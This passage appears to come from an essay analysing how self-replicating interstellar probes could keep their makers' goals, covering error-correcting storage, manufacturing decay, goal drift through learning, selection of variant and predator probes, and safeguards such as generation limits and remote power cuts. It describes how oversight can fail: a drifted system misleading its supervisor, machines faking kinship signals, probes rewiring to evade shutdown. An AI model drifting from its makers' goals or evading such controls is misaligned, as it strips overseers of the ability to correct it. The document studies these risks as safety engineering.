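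It also means the probes have much more to copy. The instruction takes up 48 bytes, while a network with 500 billion adjustable numbers, at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, about 20 billion times as much. A probe has to copy both to pass on its goal.

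## Copying instructions and hardware without error

Copying can go wrong in two ways. Bits in the stored instructions may change, so the child starts with different instructions. Or the instructions may arrive intact but the factory builds the child badly, with a bearing slightly off centre or a light sensor less sensitive than the plan requires. Engineers can make changed bits extremely rare with little effort. Manufacturing faults are harder to prevent, but they are less likely to change the probes' goals.

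### Repairing stored instructions

The simplest protection is to keep several copies of the instructions and take a majority vote on every bit. If three copies hold 1, 1 and 0, the probe reads the bit as 1 and rewrites the odd one out. The vote goes wrong only if two copies of the same bit flip between one repair and the next. If each flips with a small probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of that is about 3*p*². With an odd number *N* of copies, *m* = (*N* + 1)/2 of them have to flip, and the chance is about

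C(*N*, *m*) × *p*^(*m*),

where C(*N*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* copies out of *N*.

In a forum comment, Finnveden applied this formula to ordinary computer memory, using a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day. An unprotected bit would have a 0.4 per cent chance of lasting a billion years unchanged. With three copies and a daily vote, the bit's chance of failing over the same period would be about one in four billion.

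Whole copies take up a lot of memory. An *error-correcting code* adds a smaller number of check bits, calculated from the data, so that only certain strings of bits are valid. If any two valid strings differ in at least 2*e* + 1 places, a string with up to *e* errors is still closer to the original than to any other valid string, so the machine can restore it. Keeping three copies of each bit is a crude error-correcting code. Its valid strings are 000 and 111, which differ in three places, so it can correct one error.

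Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, a paper about a self-replicating factory for the Moon, review several better codes. One of these, a Reed–Solomon code that spacecraft use, turns 223 bytes of data into 255 and can repair any 16 damaged bytes, but needs 14 per cent more memory. Because it works on whole bytes, it copes well with damage to a run of neighbouring bits. Ellery and Eiben recommend storing five copies of the description, like the five computers on the Space Shuttle, and using several layers of codes. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, adds that error correction would also suit an interstellar probe, but the Moon factory's kill switches would not, because they work by withholding supplies.

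Ellery and Eiben consider an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per bit desirable for a lunar fleet of up to a million machines. At that rate, copying a billion-bit description would introduce an error about once in a million copies, so the whole fleet would produce about one altered description. A Galactic fleet of a hundred billion probes would produce about 100,000, so it needs a much stricter standard.

A probe also has to calculate with its instructions, and an early error in a long calculation can make everything after it wrong. The probe can guard against this by splitting the calculation into steps, running each step on several pieces of hardware and passing on the most common answer, a method that goes back to a 1952 paper by von Neumann. The error rate falls exponentially as hardware is added, so the amount needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Finnveden and colleagues,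 citing von Neumann and a 1990 paper by Nicholas Pippenger, conclude that the computation needed to perform *w* operations reliably grows as *w* log *w*. Going from a billion operations to a billion billion therefore only doubles the hardware needed for each step.

### An example with a hundred billion probes

Suppose the goal takes up 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. Once a year, every probe compares its copies of the goal and repairs them by a vote on each bit. Each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between repairs, about 180 times the rate in Finnveden's estimate. The fleet has 10¹¹ probes and lasts 10⁹ years, so it holds 10²⁹ of these votes in total. The expected number of uncorrected errors is 10²⁹ times the chance that a vote fails.

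| Copies per probe | Chance that one vote fails | Expected uncorrected errors in the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 10⁻⁶ | 10²³ |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 10¹² |
| 9 | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 13 |
| 11 | 4.6 × 10⁻³⁴ | 0.00005 |
| 15 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

With nine copies, about 13 bits go wrong among a hundred billion probes in a billion years. Fifteen copies make even one error very unlikely and together take up less than two gigabytes. If the goal includes a terabyte network like the one in the previous section, it has 8,000 times as many bits. Nine copies would then leave about 100,000 errors, but with fifteen the expected number would still be 5 × 10⁻¹².

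The repair schedule matters more than the size of the file. If the probes sleep through their flights and repair their memory only once every 500 years, each bit has 500 times as long to flip. Fifteen copies would then leave about 5,000 errors, and it would take nineteen to bring the expected number below one. According to *Prospect of von Neumann probes and the implications for the Sagan-Tipler debate*, Matloff regards the stability of computer memory on interstellar flights as an unresolved problem. At the least, a probe should wake regularly to check its memory.

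### Faults that affect every copy

These tiny numbers depend on errors being independent, meaning that a flip in one copy does not make a flip in the others more likely. Finnveden and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for small hardware errors but not for larger events, such as a meteor hitting the computer. They add that such events are rare and usually noticeable, and that copies stored elsewhere can replace whatever is lost. A damaged probe could request a fresh copy from a neighbour five light years away and start receiving it ten years later. But Ellery and Eiben would limit their machines' combined computing power by stopping them from transmitting to one another, which would also prevent this kind of recovery.

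Unnoticed faults are more dangerous. If all fifteen copies are in the same type of memory chip, and a certain data pattern makes that chip store a wrong bit, the copies will agree on the wrong value. A damaged voting circuit could also write the same mistake into every copy. If a single circuit took all 10²⁹ votes, it would have to do this less than once in that many votes. A separate circuit for each copy would help. Tampering also defeats the vote, because someone who can rewrite one copy can probably rewrite them all.

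Suppose that a fault shared by all of a probe's copies alters its goal once in every 10¹⁸ probe-years. The fleet runs for 10²⁰ probe-years, so this would happen about 100 times, whether each probe carried fifteen copies or fifteen thousand. Beyond about a dozen copies, the makers would probably gain more by using several unrelated designs of memory and voting circuit than by adding more copies.

### Stillborn copies

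A probe could also be designed not to run altered instructions. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, reports that the physicist Frank Tipler made this point in 1980. Tipler accepted that mutation was a danger but argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan for it. They could build in restrictions so basic that no altered copy would ever work, and a simple checksum might be enough.

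A *checksum* is a short number calculated from a whole file. The parent passes it on with the description, and the child recalculates it before starting up. If the two numbers differ, the child stays off. With a good 256-bit checksum, a random alteration would go undetected about once in 10⁷⁷ times. The parent has to pass on the original checksum, because a new one calculated from an altered description would match it. The checking routine also needs protection, because a damaged one might accept any file.

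Ellery and Eiben suggest that designers might make self-replicating machines in which every mutation causes a breakdown. One way would be to scramble the description so that it can be unscrambled only if every bit is correct. A flipped bit in the mission would then also garble the plan of the furnace, so a probe with the wrong mission could not reproduce. The designers would still want to correct errors before unscrambling, or they would lose a probe to every stray flip.

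An intruder can get past an ordinary checksum by changing the description and calculating a new checksum to match. A digital signature is better, since producing it takes a secret key that the makers can keep at home. But an intruder with a workshop might replace the part that checks the signature.

Wiley thinks critics greatly exaggerate the risk of mutation. He points out that ordinary computer memory leaks charge, so the computer has to rewrite every bit many times a second, and it does so with almost no undetected errors. He also compares probes with human cells, which divide about 10¹⁶ times in a person's lifetime, roughly 100,000 times the number of replications needed to put a probe at every star. From this he estimates that the risk of a runaway "cancer" in the whole fleet is about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer.

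The comparison with memory is better than the one with cells, which is based on the total number of copies rather than how many are made one after another. According to Ellery, human cells usually stop dividing after about 50 rounds. A line of probes crossing the Galaxy in short hops would go through more than 10,000 generations, so unrepaired errors would have far longer to build up.

### Errors in manufacture

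A checksum can detect errors in copied instructions but not hardware faults such as a blunt cutting tool. Freitas and Merkle cite an example from Chris Phoenix, a writer on nanotechnology, in which a badly built robot arm tends to build more arms with the same fault, even though the blueprint hasn't changed. Yudkowsky has compared this to prions, misfolded proteins that spread their shape without any change in DNA.

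In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald (2015) argues that copying errors would eventually stop self-replicating probes from spreading. Kowald takes the idea from biology. Ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins, are partly made of protein, so inaccurate ribosomes may build even worse ones until the cell can no longer make proteins. Biologists call this an *error catastrophe*. Mathematical models from the 1970s showed that it happens only below a critical level of accuracy. Living cells normally stay above that level, where the error rate settles down.

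Kowald's model describes probes below the critical level. Let *S* be how well a probe works, starting at 1 for the launched probe, and let *q* be the fraction of that ability that survives each copying. After *n* generations,

*S* = *q*ⁿ.

A worse probe takes longer to build the next one. If copying becomes impossible when *S* falls to *S*_d, the copying time is

*T* = *k*/(*S* − *S*_d),

where *k* sets the overall speed. Kowald supposes that each copy loses 5 per cent of its parent's ability, so *q* = 0.95, and that copying fails at *S*_d = 0.1. He sets *k* at 425 to make the first copying take 500 years, as in Freitas's design.

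By the 20th generation, making a copy takes about 1,600 years, by the 40th about 15,000 and by the 44th about 91,000. Copying stops at around the 45th. With stars 5 light years apart and probes travelling at a hundredth of light speed, the frontier takes 29,000 years to advance the first 100 light years and another 114,000 to advance the next 100. It never gets beyond about 225 light years. Probes that didn't decay would reach that distance in 45,000 years.

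Kowald calls this a toy model and chose the 5 per cent loss as an illustration. The range depends heavily on it:

| Ability lost per generation | Generations before copying fails | Range with hops of 5 light years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 225 light years |
| 1% | 229 | about 1,100 light years |
| 0.1% | 2,301 | about 11,500 light years |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | about 115,000 light years |

To cross the Galaxy, the probes would have to keep the loss to about one part in 9,000 per generation. The model also treats all probes in a generation alike, although the better-made ones would probably leave more descendants.

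### Would the makers accept this?

Kowald agrees that engineers could build a probe that never decays, but he thinks no rational civilisation would build one. Long-lived animals reach 100 to 200 years, and he estimates that people who had abolished ageing would live about 1,000 years on average before an accident or disease killed them. Even without decay, a probe in his model needs 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away. Nobody who paid for it would live to see the result, so people would want probes that explore nearby stars quickly.

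Accuracy also takes time. A more accurate factory rejects more parts and has to build its own inspection machines. A very inaccurate factory is also slow, because its machines work badly. The fastest design has an intermediate level of accuracy, which Kowald argues is too low to avoid an error catastrophe. Designers might add some accuracy to get a few more generations, but they would have no reason to add enough to prevent the catastrophe.

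Kowald draws this curve without numbers, although his conclusion depends on them. Suppose that a probe accurate enough never to decay takes 600 years to copy itself instead of 500. Kowald's probes are ahead at first, but the accurate ones overtake them at the eighth star, 40 light years out, after 8,800 years. If accuracy adds only 20 years to the copying time, they overtake at the third star, after about 3,060 years. Kowald guesses that intelligent aliens live a few thousand years at most, so even impatient makers might prefer the accurate design if it adds little to the copying time.

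Makers who look further ahead have a stronger reason to devote resources to accurate copying. The AGI systems that Finnveden and colleagues describe would be among them, since they needn't age or die. Wiley describes a computerised civilisation whose members travel in the same ships that explore and replicate, so they would depend on the thousandth generation being well made. People who expect to die can also care about the distant future, as anyone trying to fix a goal for a million years presumably does.

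These exceptions matter a great deal for Kowald's explanation of why we see no alien probes, because it has to hold for every civilisation. His argument is quite plausible as a prediction about a cheap survey of nearby stars. Makers who wanted a small fleet might even welcome the decay, though a deliberate limit on generations would be more predictable.

### Keeping the factory accurate

Ellery says that error correction in the stored description eliminates the catastrophe, but in Kowald's model the machines deteriorate even when the description is unchanged. Ellery's more relevant reply is that precise measurement and calibration can keep manufacturing accurate over the generations, although he gives this only a sentence and cites a popular history of precision engineering.

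Calibration could keep inaccuracy from growing with every generation. Let *x* be the parent's inaccuracy and *ax* + *b* the child's, where *a* is the share that the parent passes on and *b* is the new error from each copying. If *a* is less than 1, the inaccuracy settles at *b*/(1 − *a*). For example, if the parent passes on half its inaccuracy and each copying adds a new error of 5 per cent, the inaccuracy levels off at 10 per cent. If the child inherits all of the parent's inaccuracy, the inaccuracy keeps growing until the factory fails.

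Calibration lowers *a* by checking parts against something other than the parent. A probe could measure lengths by the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, since that wavelength is the same at every star. Machinists can also make a flat surface without a flat reference, by grinding three plates against each other in turn. Rough tools can therefore make more precise ones, and toolmakers have used them this way for centuries.

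Standard parts make errors easier to catch. *Machines making other machines* (Levine, 2005) describes self-replicating blocks developed at MIT. A small set of rules was enough to detect and remove wrongly placed blocks during copying. But people had made those blocks, and a probe would have to make its own from rock. Nobody has tested whether calibration keeps a complete factory accurate over even a few generations.

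Ageing during the flight is a separate problem, because a machine must survive the journey before it can build a new copy from fresh metal. Marinko leaves open whether glassy metals or parts that heal themselves when heated could last more than 10,000 years in transit.

### What happens to the goal

Most uncorrected errors in the instructions would do nothing noticeable or would stop the probe from working. As with von Neumann's tape, the dangerous errors are those that change the mission but leave the probe able to reproduce. Probes with such errors could spread if the change helped them make more copies.

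Hardware decay usually ends the mission without changing the goal. In Kowald's model, the last generation carries exactly the same instructions as the launched probe, but it can't build a successor.

Even a probe with perfectly copied instructions can misbehave, because it acts on its goal through hardware. A probe with a worn-out detector might mine a living world while still following the rule "do not disturb life". Ellery's factory would also print the neural networks as analogue circuits, so small differences in manufacture could change how a probe interprets its instructions, even if the stored description is perfect. He and Eiben recognise that correcting for these differences requires adjusting the circuits after printing, which conflicts with their aim of preventing the machines from learning so that their behaviour stays known.

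Poor manufacturing can also damage the instructions. If the factory makes memory that is a hundred times less reliable, the chance of a flip between repairs rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand. In the earlier example with fifteen copies, the expected number of uncorrected errors across the fleet would rise from 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ to about 6. A fleet could therefore begin to lose its original goal while its factories were still good enough to make more probes.

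## Goal drift through learning and selection

A probe can keep every bit of its stored goal and still end up pursuing something else. Error-correcting storage preserves the goal as the probe's makers wrote it, but as Finnveden and colleagues point out, it doesn't prevent changes that arise when a system processes new data correctly. *Goal drift* of this kind can begin in a single probe as it learns, then spread through the fleet by *selection* if changed probes make more surviving copies than unchanged ones.

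### How correct learning can change a goal

A probe has to learn in order to work, since every new system has different rock and hazards. Suppose probes check for life before they mine, and pass on what they have learned to their copies. If one star in a thousand has a living world, about 61 per cent of lines of descent will not have met one after 500 generations. In those lines, the check has never found life, so it seems a waste of time. A probe might shorten it, later run it only when something looks odd, and eventually drop it. No data has been corrupted, and each step is an understandable response to the evidence, but the probe would now mine a living world that its ancestors would have left alone.

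If a probe stores a fixed penalty for disturbing life in a separate file, the penalty would stay the same when the probe revises its estimate of how common life is. That revision might change a goal that is spread across the probe's working habits. An ontological crisis, in which the probe replaces the concepts used to define its goal, could change either kind of goal.

Finnveden and colleagues think drift could be extremely rare. People's goals change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. These changes probably helped our ancestors, because evolution gave humans rough goals that tended to lead to children, and which goals worked best depended on a person's situation. If designers could get a machine to pursue their aim directly, that cause of drift would disappear. But in a fleet of a hundred billion probes, even very rare drift could happen many times.

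### Remedies on a lone probe

To limit drift, Finnveden and colleagues would give less power to systems that have been learning for a long time, and more to systems that have barely changed since their makers tested them. Their proposal is meant for an institution with many AI systems and plenty of computers. To use it, a probe light years from help would have to carry a small version of that institution.

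A probe could regularly reset its software to a state that its makers tested before launch. This suits short, repetitive jobs such as running a furnace. But building a copy may take 500 years, and a probe that forgot everything each year would never finish. It could keep a log and reread it after each reset, but then it would also be learning from the log, and the reset software might pick up the same bad habit from centuries of entries without any sign of life.

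Resetting may be most useful at birth. The NASA study of a self-replicating lunar factory noted that an animal stores information in both its DNA and its brain, and that what the brain learns does not pass directly into the DNA. A self-replicating machine need not have this division, because its intelligence can read and update the description it passes on. If the makers imposed the division anyway, every child would start with the mind that was originally launched and would not inherit bad habits its ancestors had acquired. It would also have to work out for itself how to smelt ores that its parent had mastered, unless the parent could pass on engineering notes and nothing else.

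For long jobs, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. For example, an AI researcher might study a topic for years, while copies that spend much less time on it have to approve each new insight or design. The supervisors only need to judge whether an action would be catastrophic, not whether it is the best one. A probe can supply the extra computing, but the supervisor would depend on the system it supervises. That system repairs the supervisor's computer and supplies all its information about the planet below. If the system has come to regard the life check as pointless, it may have let the life detector decay, and the supervisor would see only a blank reading, which would suggest that the planet has no life.

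The probe could also put important decisions to a vote among copies with slightly different backgrounds. If each of five copies has a 10 per cent chance of having drifted, independently of the others, the chance that a majority have drifted is less than 1 per cent. If there are too many options to vote on, one copy can propose a plan and the others can accept or reject it. But voting protects only against random drift. Five copies on one probe study the same star through the same instruments, so they may all pick up the same habit.

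A probe could check for drift by comparing its goals with those of copies at other stars, which have had different experiences. Waiting ten years for a neighbour's answer would add little to the stay of a probe that spends 500 years copying itself, but it would triple the stay of one that needs only five. The neighbours are also likely to be close relatives, so they may have inherited the same drift.

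### Telling drift from discovery

All these remedies compare an experienced system with a less experienced one, and a disagreement between them is not always a fault. Suppose a probe has spent 300 years watching the self-repairing film of chemicals from the earlier example. It classified the film as not alive on arrival but now treats it as alive. The probe may have learned something about the film, or its standard for what deserves protection may have changed.

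Finnveden and colleagues would suspect drift if the experienced system contradicted a value its makers had stated clearly. As with a stored judge, they would also have a less informed copy review a summary of the reasoning and have several copies hear the arguments in different orders.

These tests would catch a probe that had come to give living worlds no weight. They help less with the film, because the makers never specified whether it counts as life.

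The probe could show a fresh copy all 300 years of observations and see whether the copy agrees with it. But if the copy agrees, that may be because the same observations made its values drift in the same way. The ideal judge would know enough to understand the case without that knowledge changing its values, which may sometimes be impossible.

Which changes count as drift also depends on what the makers wanted. Finnveden and colleagues warn that their methods suppress every kind of change in values, including change through reflection, which they hope many people would welcome. Makers who had chosen a fixed procedure for reflection would want to keep some of those changes. Makers who feared all change could instead have the machines avoid any fact or argument that had caused trouble before, or even stop developing new ideas and technology. A survey probe could not do this, since its job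 is to find things that nobody has seen.

### Machines that leave more descendants

The NASA study considered how a changed goal could spread, under the heading "Sociobiology of machines". Sociobiologists explain the social behaviour of animals by natural selection acting on genes. Critics challenge them to locate a trait such as distrust of strangers in the genes. The NASA team thought the theory might fit machines better than animals, because a machine's behaviour is known to be located in the program it copies to its offspring.

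In the team's simplest case, one machine concentrates on reproducing and neglects its other tasks. Its offspring inherit the neglect, and their kind may soon dominate the population. To see how soon, suppose that a survey probe spends one-eleventh of its material on instruments and transmitters. A variant that leaves them out can make 10 per cent more copies. If one probe in a million is a variant at the start, the ratio of variants to originals after *n* generations is

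10⁻⁶ × 1.1ⁿ,

which reaches 1 when *n* = ln(10⁶)/ln(1.1), or about 145. The table gives the result for other advantages. The slow fleet takes 1,000 years per generation, and the fast one, which travels at a tenth of light speed and copies itself in five years, takes 55.

| Extra copies per generation | Generations until variants match originals | Slow fleet | Fast fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,388 | 1.4 million years | 76,000 years |
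| 10% | 145 | 145,000 years | 8,000 years |
| 50% | 34 | 34,000 years | 1,900 years |
| 100% | 20 | 20,000 years | 1,100 years |

If both kinds draw on the same limited supply, the originals shrink in number, and after another 145 generations only one machine in a million is an original. If there is enough fresh rock for both kinds, the originals' share falls just as fast, but their numbers can keep growing and the survey continues.

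The NASA team thought that more complicated behaviour could evolve in the same way. A machine that happened to help machines like itself and dismantle the rest would leave more of its kind, so a preference for kin could spread without anyone programming it. It would then be risky for a machine to let an unrelated one inspect it closely, so machines might come to rely on signals of kinship instead. Other machines could fake these signals to obtain repairs and energy, or to get close enough to attack. Selection would then favour machines that could detect the fakes.

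Unrelated machines might even begin to help each other, provided they operated for a long time, stayed in contact and depended on one another. Each would need to remember which machines had helped it and judge whether another machine could return the help. The team suggested that if machines became this sophisticated, people might no longer have the right to command them.

These predictions apply better to a crowded factory on the Moon than to probes at different stars, which last long enough but rarely meet. Kin preference and deception would matter mainly in star systems where several lineages had settled. A probe can neglect its task without meeting any others, so neglect is the more serious danger for an interstellar fleet.

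### Selection at a spreading frontier

The 145-generation figure assumes that all the probes compete with one another wherever they are. In a fleet that spreads from star to star, a variant's prospects depend on where it appears. If probes already occupy all the surrounding stars, the variant has nowhere to send its extra copies. At the frontier, each empty star goes to the first probe to arrive, so speed matters more than the number of copies.

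Suppose that a survey probe needs 50 years to reach the next star, 500 years to copy itself and another 50 years to finish its survey before it sends the copies on. A variant that skips the survey takes 550 years per generation instead of 600. After 6,600 years it has advanced twelve stars and the originals eleven. From then on, it claims the empty stars ahead of it, and it also spreads sideways. If the Galaxy is treated as a flat disc, the angle that the variant covers on each side of its starting point is

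√(*r*² − 1) × ln(*R*/*R*₀),

where *r* is the variant's speed divided by the originals' speed (here 12/11), *R*₀ is the distance from home at which it appeared and *R* is the distance that the originals have reached elsewhere. A variant that appears 50 light years out holds half the frontier by the time the originals are about 1,800 light years from home. It doesn't surround them completely until about 67,000 light years, most of the way across the Galaxy.

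Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out where this kind of selection ends. In his model, a "seed" lands at a star, grows a colony there and launches more seeds. Let *N* be the number that it launches and *A* the number that have to set out for one to survive the journey. At the very edge, where every star is still empty, each colony founds on average

*G* = *N*/*A*

new ones. If *G* is greater than 1, a colony has some growth to spare. It could launch earlier, before it had gathered enough for so many seeds, or aim them at more distant stars, and its descendants would still replace themselves while pulling ahead. Any lineage that did so would become the new leading edge. This continues until *G* falls to 1, when there is no growth left to trade for speed. The leaders then move as fast as they can without dying out, and of all the seeds that a colony launches, only one on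 average founds another colony.

When losses are this heavy, tougher seeds are a large advantage. If the risk per light year is constant and only one plain seed in a trillion survives the journey, halving that risk raises the chance of survival to one in a million, and halving the risk again raises the chance to one in a thousand. Frontier colonies would therefore put their resources into armour and speed. A lineage would fall behind its rivals if it carried out a survey that delayed the next launch or used material that could have gone into seeds.

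Hanson's result requires colonists whose values vary or can change, colonies free to act on those values, no enforceable property rights in unclaimed stars, and enough generations for selection to work. *Space races*, a paper on fast settlement from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, points out that a model with long journeys has few generations, so competition between lineages might lead to different strategies. For example, if the makers launched one probe from home directly to each galaxy, selection could still act within each galaxy but not between galaxies, because there would be no chain of copying between them.

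In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) adds that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but on larger scales they mostly compete. If every lineage in a fleet kept the same rule about when to launch, none would be faster than the others, so the rule could last until a lineage broke it.

The model gives much less detail about the settled region behind the frontier, where most of the stars would be. Hanson expected few colonists to stay there, and expected those few to be in a hurry to catch up. When a correspondent objected that mutations would produce "squatters" who stayed behind, Hanson replied on a mailing list in April 1998 that this sounded plausible. He had not modelled it, and thought it unclear how much mutation there would be.

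### Probes that consume other probes

One kind of mutant could do well in the settled region by taking apart other probes. Their refined metal and finished components would probably be easier to use than raw rock. Some writers have suggested that such predators explain why astronomers see no probes. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested the idea with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. Let *R* be the number of prey probes at a star and *P* the number of predators, both in thousands. Leaving out travel between stars, the equations are

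d*R*/d*t* = *b*_R *R*(1 − *R*/*K*) − *d*_R *RP*

d*P*/d*t* = *b*_P *PR* − *d*_P *P*.

Prey multiply at a rate *b*_R until they approach *K*, the most the star can support, and predators destroy them at a rate that depends on how often the two meet. Predators multiply only by consuming prey, and otherwise die off at a rate *d*_P. Forgan used *b*_R = 0.6, *d*_R = 1.333, *b*_P = 1, *d*_P = 1 and *K* = 20, with time in millions of years. He started with 1,800 prey and 1,000 predators.

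At a single star with no limit on prey, both populations rise and fall in a cycle of 8.6 million years. With a limit, the swings die away and the populations settle where both rates of change are zero, at *R* = *d*_P/*b*_P = 1 and *P* = (*b*_R/*d*_R)(1 − *R*/*K*) ≈ 0.43. These values correspond to 1,000 prey and about 430 predators at a star that could support 20,000 prey.

Forgan then linked 500 stars in a network, with probes travelling between neighbours, and varied the conditions.

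| Conditions | Result |
|---|---|
| All stars alike | The swings die away and total numbers settle |
| All stars alike, with a millionth of the travel | Numbers take 200 to 400 million years to settle, at similar totals |
| Prey multiply faster at some stars | Totals keep swinging, mainly every 8.8 million years |
| Some stars support more prey | Totals swing without a clear rhythm |
| More probes leave some stars than others | Stars fall out of step, but total predators and prey still swing together |

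Forgan concluded that predators don't explain the absence of visible probes, because large numbers of prey survive. But the loss would be serious for the makers of a survey. If all the stars are alike, the single-star figures imply that predators hold the prey at about 5 per cent of the number that the stars could support. Faster copying wouldn't help, because the extra survey probes would just feed more predators. The settled number of prey depends only on how quickly predators multiply and die.

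The timings are less informative than the pattern. At Forgan's growth rate, prey take more than a million years to double in number, while Freitas's design copies itself in about 500 years. Nobody knows realistic values for the predators, and different values could leave far fewer or far more prey.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, object that Forgan's predators starve when they run out of prey. Foxes can't eat grass, but a mutant probe could probably still mine asteroids. In their model, *x* is the number of original probes and *y* the number of predators:

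d*x*/d*t* = α*x* − β*xy* − *Bx*

d*y*/d*t* = δ*xy* − γ*y* + *Ay* + *Bx*.

The new term *Ay* is the predators' growth from raw material, and *Bx* is the rate at which originals mutate into predators. With α = 1, β = 0.5, γ = 0.2, δ = 0.1, *A* = 0.95 and *B* = 0.01, the originals decline whenever *y* is above (α − *B*)/β, which is 1.98. Since the predators can grow on raw material alone, they eventually pass that level and stay above it, so the originals die out even if the mutation happens only once. The predators then multiply at a rate of *A* − γ = 0.75, compared with 1 for a fleet that never mutated.

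Predation in this model barely reduces the number of probes in the long run, but it removes all the originals. Chen and colleagues assume a designer would want continued growth, so they advise against a code that disables a probe when it can no longer recognise its relatives. Linking recognition to resource gathering might let a single mutation alter both, producing predators that eat only the originals and hold down the whole population. That advice makes sense if the aim is to have as many probes as possible. Makers who care about the survey would get nothing from a population of predators, so they should still want altered copies to stop working. A checksum at start-up would largely avoid the risk of a single mutation altering both functions, because it is separate from resource gathering.

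Chen and colleagues also leave out distance, which gives the originals some protection. Wiley pictures the fleet as a growing disc and the predators as a second disc that starts later, somewhere inside it. Predators also have to stop to copy themselves, so at equal speed they never reach the frontier. If they stopped less often, they could overtake the originals in one direction, but not in all directions at once. This argument assumes endless space, but in the Galaxy the frontier eventually runs out of stars, and then the predators can catch up. The originals could also lose the frontier sooner if the mutants were faster, as in Hanson's model.

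### Copying faithfully or adapting

Selection requires inherited differences, so perfect copying would prevent it. Ellery and Eiben want their lunar factory neither to evolve nor to learn, but they admit that error correction may only slow evolution, because some errors will get through if the population grows large enough.

Perfect copying has a drawback, though, which Eubanks (2008) helps to explain in *Survival Strategies*. Anything with the same chance of surviving each year is certain to be lost eventually if that chance is below 100 per cent, but making copies can give it a chance of lasting for ever. Suppose each copy has only a 50 per cent chance of lasting a year. Someone who starts with one copy, replaces the losses and adds one more every year has a 29 per cent chance of never losing them all. As with copies of the instructions, this works only if the copies fail independently.

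Identical probes share their faults, so a single fault can destroy them all. Eubanks imagines an environment where it is safe to act on every odd-numbered turn except turn 999, when acting is fatal. A population that always acts on odd turns does well until turn 999 and then dies out. In a varied population, some members happen not to act on that turn, and their descendants survive. Alternatively, a single intelligent system could predict the danger, but it would have to keep learning. Eubanks argues that this strategy becomes a problem if the system can modify itself, and connects the problem with Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. A probe that can rewrite itself without restriction therefore has no general way to prove that the new version won't shut down, though it may still be able to prove this for simple, restricted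 changes.

Variation keeps some probes alive, but they may no longer pursue their makers' mission. The probes that sat out turn 999 might be good surveyors, or might have survived because they had stopped surveying.

Ellery and Eiben consider a compromise in which the machines may learn and evolve but designers steer the process. Designers could build some knowledge into the network before learning begins, or write a more detailed *fitness function*, the score that decides which designs get to reproduce. One group used such a score, based on pulling power, to evolve the wheels and chassis of a planetary rover. Ellery and Eiben doubt that designers could fully control self-replicating machines this way. They write that "partial control is no control", and that it is more dangerous than none because it creates an illusion of control. They say that nobody has properly explored the question.

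Their doubt seems justified for probes at other stars. When engineers evolve a rover on a computer, the computer scores each design by their criteria and discards those that do badly. But a distant probe reproduces if it can find metal and energy, even if its makers would have scored it badly. Eiben's EvoSphere, a proposed system of evolving robots, deals with this by building every robot at a single centre that people can shut down, but an interstellar fleet has no such centre.

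The makers could still have some variety without open-ended evolution. They could design and test twenty different probes before launch, with different memory, furnaces and tactics but the same mission, and give every probe exact plans for all twenty. A fault in one design would be unlikely to destroy the whole fleet. Selection could make the fastest-replicating design more common, but it could not produce a new one, as long as the plans stayed intact and the probes did not pass on what they had learned. However, the fleet would have no way to deal with a hazard that defeated all twenty designs.

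## Keeping the power to stop or correct the probes

Accurate copying and checks on learning make faults rarer, but a large enough fleet will still have some. The makers therefore need ways to limit how far a fault can spread and to stop or correct existing probes, and engineers have proposed several.

| Safeguard | How it works | Cost to the mission | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation limit | Each round of copying uses up one count | The probes stop at a fixed range | One inherited fault frees a whole line of descent |
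| Shrinking tail | Parent and child both lose a piece of memory at each copying | Slower growth, in the safest version | A second counter sticks |
| "Vitamin" parts | Probes cannot make one essential part | The makers must launch the whole stock | Probes learn to make the part |
| Broadcast instructions | Probes build only while home sends the plan | Centuries of transmission, and little room to adapt | Probes record the plan or work it out |
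| Directed probes | Only some probes can reproduce, under orders from home | Long waits for orders | Relays break, or the wrong people give the orders |
| Remote power cut | A signal disconnects the main power supply | A receiver in every probe | Probes rewire themselves |
| Predators | Other machines take surplus probes apart | A second fleet | They start too late, or need controlling themselves |

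### Counting generations

The NASA study of a lunar factory suggested putting a cut-off command in the machines' stored description. The machines would count down by one each generation and stop replicating at zero.

If every probe makes *n* copies and the limit is *g* generations, the total number of probes, including the one launched, is

1 + *n* + *n*² + … + *n*^*g* = (*n*^(*g*+1) − 1)/(*n* − 1).

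With two copies per probe, a limit of 10 generations gives 2,047 probes and a limit of 20 gives 2,097,151. The formula holds only if each probe stops after *n* copies. Without that limit on copies, the launched probe could keep building first-generation copies forever.

A generation limit also restricts range. If each generation travels 5 light years, 20 generations reach 100 light years from home. Ivliev counts roughly 10,000 star systems within that distance, so the fleet would have about 210 probes for each. Crossing the Galaxy in short hops takes more than 10,000 generations, and a limit that high would not usefully restrict the number of probes.

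Suppose the counter in one tenth-generation probe stops counting down, and all its descendants inherit the fault. When the rest of the fleet stops at generation 20, this line has 2,047 members, as many as it should. By generation 30 it has 2.1 million, as many as the whole planned fleet, and by generation 40 it has 2.1 billion. A counter that skips a single count does far less harm, because it gives the line only one extra generation, or 2,048 more probes.

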